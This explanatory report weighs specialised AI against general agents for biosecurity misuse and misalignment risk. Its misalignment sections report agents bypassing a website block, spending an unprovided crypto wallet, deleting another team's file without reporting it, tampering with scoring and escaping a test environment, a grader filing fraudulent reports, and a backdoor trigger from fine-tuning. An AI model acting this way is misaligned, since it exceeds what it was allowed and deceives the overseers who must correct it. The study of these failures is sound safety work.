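Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is the best-known success for specialised systems. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold could learn from many thousands of structures that scientists had measured over decades, and its designers could check each prediction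 against a measured shape. General models can use such systems as tools, so a lab may not have to choose between a specialised protein model and a general model for planning the research.

Driving also suits a specialised system. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But in November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Ordinary driving provides a lot of data, but events like these are rare, and handling them can take some understanding of what other people are trying to do.

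Smaller jobs can suit specialised systems too. Rathi and Radford needed a model that could pick out medical words in context to filter their training data. They trained two small models for this, with 122 million parameters in total, which did better than a general model with 395 million. The small models improved slightly more when half of their training text came from medical papers. A lab that needs to process billions of documents for such a job can save money and get better results by specialising.

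All three examples have plenty of relevant data and a clear measure of success. But a clear measure isn't enough. Programming contests have one, and general models still overtook the specialised model because OpenAI could train them on the same kind of measure. Specialising seems most promising when the skill also depends little on language and general reasoning, as protein folding does.

### What each extra domain costs

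Training a specialised model can be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens. One training run of the largest would cost roughly $20,000, by a common rule of thumb and at the $4 an hour they assume for a chip. That estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the data, which scientists had already collected and made public. A lab that had to collect its own data, as Waymo did with a fleet of cars, could easily spend most of its budget on it.

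A general system costs much more to train, but it spreads that cost over many uses. Suppose the invented lab wants to serve *n* domains. The general agent costs 5 to build, plus 0.1 to adapt to each domain, while a separate specialised system for each domain costs 0.5. Then:

cost of the general route = 5 + 0.1*n*

cost of the specialised route = 0.5*n*

The specialised route is cheaper for up to 12 domains, but for 50 domains it costs 25, compared with 10 for the general route. Once the general agent exists, adding a domain costs only 0.1, so a manager who considers one new product at a time will almost never choose a specialised system.

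That manager would be ignoring the agent's danger. The general route saves 15 across 50 domains, but the agent has an expected loss of 40. If both routes brought the same benefits, the specialised route would be better for society as long as its systems' average chance of causing a catastrophe was below 0.00005, a sixth of the security tool's. Systems for reading invoices or scheduling appointments could easily be that safe. But 50 systems as dangerous as the security tool would together be nearly four times as likely as the agent to cause a catastrophe.

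Filtered versions of a general model have the same cost problem. A lab that wants one version with virology and another without it has to train two models, and even a version that few people use needs computers to run it. The removable modules in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* avoid the extra training runs but slightly reduce general ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that keeping or removing each of four modules gives one model 16 combinations. Anthropic helped develop the method but has not used it in any production model, and warns that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

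Leaving out data can also weaken a model in less obvious ways. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, and found that language models can do best with no filtering at all. Removing dangerous text is a different aim, and O'Brien and colleagues found no general loss from removing 8% of documents. But to make a language model truly narrow, a lab would have to discard far more, including text it might have learned to reason from.

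The invented lab could therefore probably train its protein model from scratch for the 0.2 it has budgeted. It is unlikely to get a strong security tool that way, because finding and fixing flaws depends on understanding code, documentation and what the programmer intended. Instead of spending 5 on its own agent, it could fine-tune an open-weight general model. But the tool would then keep most of that model's other abilities, and fine-tuning can change how a model behaves outside the target domain.

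## Whether specialised systems lower the risk of misuse

A system's danger depends on both how many people it enables to do serious harm and how great that harm can be, and these don't always rise or fall together. The invented lab gives its protein model a 0.0002 chance of causing a catastrophe, a twentieth of the general agent's 0.004. This gap seems natural because the protein model can do only one kind of thing, but its narrowness alone doesn't show that both factors are low.

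GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separates the two in a model with six parameters. The model starts with the number of people who have the resources and the intent to attack. It goes on to their chances of technical and operational success, and ends with the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. A shorter version is enough for comparing AI systems:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

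A system that teaches beginners what experts already know raises the first two terms. One that designs something more harmful than anything known raises the last term, even if only a few specialists can use it. Most of the evidence on both kinds of system comes from biology.

### Why a narrow system might be safer

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to plan the work, get materials, succeed in the laboratory and avoid getting caught. A general agent might help with all of this, whereas a protein model can help with only one part and can't provide explanations to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

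Specialised tools are also hard to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that users often have to pick the right tool, prepare its inputs correctly, write their own scripts, interpret technical output and connect several tools. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, judged that scientific novices were unlikely to manage this alone, since they would need programming skills as well as knowledge of biology. He also thought that most biological tools posed limited risk.

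Many narrow systems outside biology have no dangerous capabilities. A model that reads invoices, for example, adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, whoever has access to it.

### Why it might not be

A specialised system is no safer than a general one if the danger lies within its domain. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs only a system with powerful biological abilities. It predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

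The best-known early warning came from drug discovery. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and his co-authors reported that AI they used to look for medicines could also propose highly toxic chemicals, though they did not make any. Their system was very narrow, and the same abilities that made it useful for finding medicines also gave it a harmful use.

Requiring expertise also reduces the risk less than it might seem, because the many people it keeps out are the ones least likely to succeed anyway. According to Halstead, thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. A tool that only they can operate would not enlarge that group, but it could make some of them more dangerous. Halstead's main worry about biological tools is that they could advance the scientific frontier and so make deadlier attacks possible.

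A specialised system can reduce the number of people able to do harm while increasing the worst harm any of them could do. How often this happens depends on what existing tools can do.

### A rating of 57 biological tools

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a risk index for biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how they made it. The researchers searched eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and found 1,131 tools, from which they selected 57 of the most advanced. They scored each one on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the results. A tool's rating therefore depends on who can get it as well as on what it can do.

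| Rating | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the 13 Red tools (at least eight) are open source. Nobody can recall the open-source tools or restrict them effectively.

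Even among the most advanced tools, half needed no immediate action, which supports Halstead's view that the danger is concentrated in a minority. The shares don't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the researchers picked the 57 for being advanced. The high share of open tools among the Red tools may be partly due to the scoring, since availability counts towards a tool's rating.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't list the tools it assessed. Withholding the list is sensible because a public ranking would also help people who want to misuse the tools, but it prevents outside scientists from checking the ratings.

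An index like this also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory to rate new tools as they come out. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tool, though RAND says the result won't certify that the tool is safe.

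Both projects leave a gap that is hard to fill. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* observes that little published work directly measures these models' security-relevant capabilities. Halstead explains that testing a chatbot mostly means checking whether it gives novices information that experts already have, whereas testing a design tool may mean finding out whether it can produce a new danger. Confirming that the design works could mean making it. Researchers therefore know least about the ceiling of harm, which specialised tools seem most likely to raise.

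### Few of these tools have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 biological AI models released since about September 2024, including leading general-purpose language models that can do biology. Only 3.2% of these have any documented safeguard against misuse. The share is 95% among the leading language models and 1.4%, or roughly 17 models, among the rest.

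In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported an earlier count of just over 360 models, which found safeguards on fewer than 3%. The two figures don't show a trend, because the newer count covers more kinds of model. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable biological models tended to have more safeguards. That is somewhat reassuring, and so is the likelihood that many of the others don't need any.

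Part of the difference comes from who builds the systems. A few rich companies make the leading language models and run them on their own computers. Universities make most of the published biological models, often cheaply, and academic biology has a strong tradition of sharing. Epoch AI found that 3.8% of the models were available only through a hosted interface, where the developer can watch what users do. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug companies already restrict many of their tools for commercial reasons, and that open-source tools from universities and research institutes worried her more.

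The usual safeguards also suit language models better than specialised systems. A person who asks a chatbot for help often reveals what the help is for, and the chatbot can refuse. A protein model takes in one sequence and returns another, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker might enter the same sequence. Carter and Wheeler's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* suggests recording how a user arrived at a design and attaching a signed copy of the record to the design, so that a company asked to make the DNA could judge the purpose.

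Another proposal is to leave data on viruses and toxins out of training. The developers of Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that reads and designs genetic sequences, excluded certain viral sequences so that it would learn less about viruses that could hurt people. Every copy of the model has this protection, and nobody has to monitor users. The exclusion probably makes the model less useful to researchers who study those viruses to develop treatments.

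An exclusion like this limits what people can do with the model as released. But Epoch AI warns that, as with filtered language models, anyone with the weights and suitable data can restore the missing ability through further training. The filter therefore means fewer people can misuse the model, but a lab shouldn't rely on it to stop a skilled team.

Managed access is a stronger safeguard because users never get the weights. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework for sorting tools by risk, giving different users different levels of access and checking whether users are legitimate. A lab can adopt managed access only before it publishes the model's weights.

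### How much general-purpose systems help beginners

Language models have more safeguards than specialised systems, but they could also help far more people. Researchers measure uplift, or how much a system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available means, usually an internet search. Early tests found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 people worked on biological threat tasks with GPT-4 or with the internet alone. GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model.

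Later trials, which were larger and used better models, have had more mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

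Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and tended to get further through the procedures before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

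So the trial makes a huge effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling. Only nine people finished the core tasks, which is too few to detect a subtle effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI thought less of its help at the end than they had in the second week.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. A lack of tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily learn from text, was therefore only part of the problem. Better chatbots might not help much with that part, but a repeat of the trial with current models might well find more uplift. The 2025 result is not a good measure of what AI can do for beginners now.

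AI has already greatly helped novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for some tasks. Ten of the novices had no scientific background, and the other 47 could program. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

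That comparison may make the novices look better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small, and everyone knew who had AI. Even so, it is hard to attribute an effect this large to these limitations. The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with AI, so people who learn to use these systems better could gain more than the novices did.

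Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants had little difficulty getting the dual-use information they needed, despite the models' safeguards. The fact that 95% of leading language models have safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how well those safeguards work. However, test questions are less obviously suspicious than a request for a weapon, and companies have since tightened their filters.

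Together, the two trials suggest that general-purpose systems in mid-2025 enabled many more people to plan and analyse, but not many more to carry out the laboratory work. The hardest step limits how many people can do harm, so a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks doesn't mean four times as many attackers.

### What the developers say

The companies' statements about their own models are less reassuring than the laboratory trial might suggest. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that this was a major change in the companies' argument. Until a few months earlier, they had claimed that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities,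 but now they claimed that the models were safe because of their safeguards.

A system that only explains known science adds little to what a state can do, because a state already has experts and laboratories. An extremist group may have neither, so the same system could help it more.

Later evidence suggests that experts gain as well. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its safety tests, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable, but if experts gain this much, general-purpose systems may soon also increase the worst harm that misuse could cause.

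In August 2026, Guerra told Axios that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The companies that make GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro now routinely test for dangerous biological abilities. Epoch AI reports that all three models went through these tests and risk assessments before release, but that only 2.5% of all the models in its count have a documented risk assessment.

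### When an agent runs the tools

So far, general-purpose systems seem mainly to increase the number of people who can do harm, and specialised tools mainly to increase how much harm experts can do. An agent that operates specialised tools could do both. Halstead foresaw this and described a general system that would take a request in plain language, choose and run the right tool, and translate the result back into plain language. At the time, he thought such systems were not yet mature enough to empower a novice.

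In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models web access and asked them which biological tool would suit a given job. Many of these agents scored about 80% on simple questions, such as which tool could design a protein. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic scenario and they had to work out what kind of tool it required.

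The researchers then gave agents simple tasks using two real tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents could run both, but most couldn't do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to know what to tell an agent.

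This is a long way from designing a weapon, let alone making one. But handling data and working unsupervised are general skills, and agents have been improving at them quickly because companies want agents that program better. NTI's scan of the field in spring 2026 found that maturing coding agents were lowering the barriers to computational biology. The expertise needed to use a specialised tool could therefore become a much weaker barrier to misuse, even if nobody changes the tool.

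The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction as GovAI's formula. It warns that agents could lower the barriers to using biological tools, and could increase the maximum possible harm by helping skilled people combine and improve these tools. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate risk.

Agents could also weaken the tools' own protections by helping someone rebuild a restricted tool from published papers or restore abilities that developers had filtered out. The Forum cites GovAI's April 2026 analysis, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, for the concern that people may be able to recover part of what a filter removed. The Forum also concludes from recent experiments that safeguards inside a single biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or get around them. The skill needed to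 undo a filter in Evo 2 or a similar model is therefore now a weaker obstacle.

Some safeguards may work better in the agent itself, since it is the part of the system that receives the user's request. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the leading closed models often refused tasks involving viruses or other risky subjects, or a filter stopped them. These safeguards would do little against someone using an open-weight agent without such refusals.

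The Forum recommends combining limits on which tools an agent may use, extra authorisation and human review for risky work, and records of both what the user types and what the agent does with its tools. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what customers request. This screening works regardless of which software produced the design, but the companies have to keep improving it as design tools improve.

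Testing agents and specialised tools separately gives misleading estimates of risk. An agent may seem harmless in conversation and a tool may seem safe because few people can operate it, but the two may be dangerous together if the agent can operate the tool. Zakaria also argues that the risk of a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose system. The Forum wants developers to test the two together, but an academic group that publishes a protein model can't test it with agents that don't exist yet.

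### Revising the lab's risk figures

The invented lab's estimate that its protein model has a 0.0002 chance of causing a catastrophe depends on who can use the model. Suppose the lab plans to publish it and expects two malicious specialists to use it. Each has a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 0.0002. For simplicity, this assumes that all the risk comes from misuse.

If capable agents become widely available, from this lab or from others, twenty malicious people without training can also use the protein model. They are worse at everything else an attack requires, so each has only a fifth of a specialist's chance, or 0.00002. Together they add 0.0004 to the protein model's risk, which triples to 0.0006. Its score falls from 2.8 to −1.2, even though the lab hasn't changed the model.

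Agents would also help honest people. If more scientists could use the model and its benefit rose from 5 to above 6.2, the score would be positive again. But if the lab counts the extra scientists, it should also count the extra attackers.

A more powerful model raises the risk in another way. The lab fixes the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000, so it counts the ability to do greater harm as a higher chance of catastrophe. If a new version doubled everyone's chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.0004 with specialists alone and 0.0012 with agents. The two effects multiply, so a tool that is both powerful and easy to use is much riskier than one that is only powerful or only easy to use.

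The lab could host the protein model instead of publishing it, and admit only users who pass a review. Suppose this keeps out nine in ten malicious people but also loses a fifth of the benefit.

| How the lab releases the protein model | Malicious people who can use it | Chance of catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, no capable agents | 2 specialists | 0.0002 | 2.8 |
| Published, capable agents available | 2 specialists and 20 others | 0.0006 | −1.2 |
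| Hosted for vetted users, capable agents available | A tenth as many of each | 0.00006 | 3.2 |

Hosting cuts the risk by a factor of ten without making the model narrower. It would work less well against a specialist with a respectable job, who might easily pass the vetting. If vetting stopped nine in ten of the untrained people but neither of the specialists, the risk would be 0.00024 and the score 1.4, which is still much better than publishing the model.

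Specialisation does less to lower the misuse risk of the lab's other two projects. The security tool would probably be a fine-tuned general model, and its main skill is useful to attackers in any case. Its figure of 0.0003 already depends on who gets the tool. The general agent's figure of 0.004 should include the risk from people connecting it to biological tools that anyone can download, since they could do this even if the lab never builds a protein model.

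These revisions also change which projects fit within the risk limit of 0.001 that the lab considered for its whole programme. At the original estimate of 0.0002 for the protein model, that model and the restricted agent together reached the limit exactly. At 0.0006, their combined risk would be 0.0014. If the lab instead builds the security tool first, the tool and the restricted agent together have a risk of 0.0009. The hosted protein model adds only 0.00006, so all three projects fit, with a combined score of 26.7. The published version would not fit, even at the original estimate.

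## Whether specialised systems lower the risk of misalignment

Hosting a model and vetting its users protect against people who want to do harm, but not against a system that does something its developers never intended, which can happen inside the lab before any outsider has access. The case for specialised systems looks stronger for misalignment than for misuse, because a protein model that an attacker could use still can't start an attack by itself.

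### What a system needs to escape control

The most serious result of misalignment would be loss of control, in which a system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. The argument that specialised systems won't cause it has three premises:

1. Loss of control takes many different skills, such as breaking into computers, getting money and deceiving people.
2. The system has to know about its own situation, including that people are watching it and can switch it off.
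3. It has to be able to act on the world over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages.

If all three are necessary, a system that lacks any one of them is safe in this respect. AlphaFold lacks all three because it only predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Goforth quotes a similar argument that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of chatbots, made in the New York Times. Marcus points to studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or tried blackmail when its survival was at stake. He argues that AlphaFold and the software in Waymo's cars can't go wrong in this way because they work within much tighter limits. A Waymo car could kill someone, but it has no means of blackmailing an engineer or copying itself to another computer.

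It is uncertain how many skills an AI system would need for people to lose control of it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had to be good at hacking and very persistent, but they didn't have to earn money or charm anyone. A strong security tool could have the same two qualities. An agent can also do a lot of damage without knowing anything about itself, though it would probably need that knowledge to keep people from shutting it down. Labs have the most control over an agent's ability to act, because they choose which tools to connect to it.

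Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, is more concerned with a system's task than with its knowledge. A translation system could benefit from knowing a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is to turn one text into another, and the task ends with each text. If training rewards both quality and efficiency, the system has no reason to spend computation on anything else. It also has no goals for the distant future, so it gains nothing by protecting itself or gathering resources. Drexler wants labs to build stable products for tasks like this and test them thoroughly before use.

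He wrote this before chatbots became popular. Many people now translate with a model that can also write code and browse the web, so the translation task no longer limits what the system can do. His argument still applies when a lab builds a system that can only translate.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would know a great deal but take no actions. One part would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to have no lasting goals or built-in knowledge of its own situation. It could help researchers, or act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, so that other software can block the action if the probability is too high.

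Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. Fortune (2025) reports that its models will give the probability that a response is correct instead of a definite answer. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio presents the non-agentic system as a possible first step towards safe agents. He argued for it again in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), but also said that people should try several approaches because so much is at stake. Critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also expect LawZero to fall behind the leading models, which they think are advancing too fast and would cost too much to match. Falling behind would be a serious problem for a guardrail, because it has to understand what a stronger agent is doing.

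The Scientist AI isn't specialised at all. What makes it safer, if it works, is that it doesn't act. A system can be narrow and still act, or broad and not act:

| System | Broad knowledge? | Acts over many steps? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No |
| Waymo's driving system | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI, as proposed | Yes | No |
| General agent | Yes | Yes |

### Why tools tend to become agents

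In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that "tools", which give people information and leave them to act on it, will lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. As a tool gets faster, a lab gains a larger speedup by removing the person. Suppose a lab's security tool takes an hour to write a patch, and a person takes another hour to check it. If the lab makes the tool ten times faster, each patch still takes 1.1 hours, so the process is only 1.8 times as fast as before. If the lab also drops the check, the process is 20 times as fast.

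The person may also become less useful as a check. Gwern describes chess contests in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. An agent can match any tool by only giving answers, so in principle the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. But this gives little indication of how large the gap is in a given domain. AlphaFold did very well by learning from a fixed collection of structures, and language models get much of their ability from predicting text that already exists.

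*Tools want to become agents* describes a case where a tool's owner asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. This could be a problem for a Scientist AI, which would know about computers and AI, but not for a protein model, which can only output a protein.

Labs also want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that labs are building agents because users ask for them, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent anyway. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

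These arguments are mostly about what labs and customers will do, and they give little reason to think a narrow tool is dangerous while it remains a tool. But a lab that builds a tool for safety reasons should expect customers to ask for a version that acts without approval, and should decide beforehand whether it would sell one.

### How general agents have misbehaved

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things they weren't supposed to do, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The company set up a formal system for these reports in September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

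In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. When the site blocked its first request, the agent found a way around the block. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical, but the agent went ahead. In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete its task. Its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

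Both agents found a route that nobody had planned for, though neither came close to escaping control. Finding those routes took broad skills and internet access, so a system that only predicts protein shapes could not have done it. OpenAI seems to agree that access matters, since it now blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

Training may be part of the cause. An automated grader, another AI model that scores answers, checked the hospital agent's work and marked some of the responses correct. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score, so a grader that misses cheating encourages it. Forlini quotes Bengio's suspicion that this led to the Hugging Face break-in. Graders can also misbehave. On October 6, one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

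Published cases can't show how often agents misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That share probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly its models behave.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

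The table shows seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
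| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All seven models are general-purpose, yet the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so generality alone can't determine how often a model cheats. Even between two Gemini 4 models released within a week of each other, one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

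The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 9.1% to 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop. The Decoder quotes the institute as saying that training techniques, including alignment training, do a lot to shape the behaviour. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, as AISI found that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

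Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks. A strict warning that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the instructions backfired with four of the models.

So a lab can make a general agent much better behaved without making it narrower. Even the best rate isn't reassuring at scale, since 0.8% means 8,000 cases of misbehaviour in a million runs. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use. These tests can't show how much safer a protein model is, because they require the model to use ordinary software, which it can't do.

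### How specialised systems go wrong

Specialised systems can exploit a badly chosen reward too. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a case at OpenAI. OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

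This is much the same problem as an agent tampering with its own scoring. The boat in the video game had fewer ways to cheat because it could only steer.

Programs that play Go, a board game in which players surround each other's stones, have a different weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained attackers beat them all.

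KataGo's objective was still to win, so its failure came from a gap in ability, not a wrong aim. The gap matters for safety because a system that beats every human in normal play can still miss something a beginner would see. A lab that tests a specialised system only on typical cases would not find such a gap.

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they can mishandle unusual situations. In November 2026, several of them drove into a freeway closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Its cars share software, so they can all make the same mistake, but the company was able to respond by pausing driverless freeway rides across the country while keeping the cars running on city streets.

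All three systems failed within the domain they were built for, and none tried another way to reach its goal, as the hospital agent did when a website blocked it. This makes their failures easier to contain and usually easier to notice.

However, the damage from a failure depends on what the system controls, and a narrow system can control a lot. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. The software was far simpler than modern AI and had no understanding of its own situation, but it could place orders faster than people could work out what was happening. A specialised system that runs a power grid may need stricter controls than a general agent that can only edit documents.

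### When narrow training has broad effects

When a lab fine-tunes a general model for one job, any bad behaviour may spread beyond that job, as Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

They then asked the model about things unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it claimed AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The rate was much lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers chose in advance, so 20% isn't typical of everyday use.

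Models trained on secure code showed no such change. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the problem. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were misaligned when they included the phrase and mostly normal otherwise. A lab that didn't know the phrase could easily have tested this model and found nothing wrong.

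Later work found the effect in more models and with other kinds of training material. An extended version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other domains. InternetUA describes a similar effect in an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

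One explanation is that a general model learns from its training text how different kinds of people behave, including malicious ones. Training it to betray users in one setting may make it act more like a malicious person everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, provides some support for this. The researchers identified a pattern inside the model that they associated with a toxic character, and training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to largely undo the misalignment. A model trained only on protein data has not learned how people behave, so it has no malicious character to imitate.

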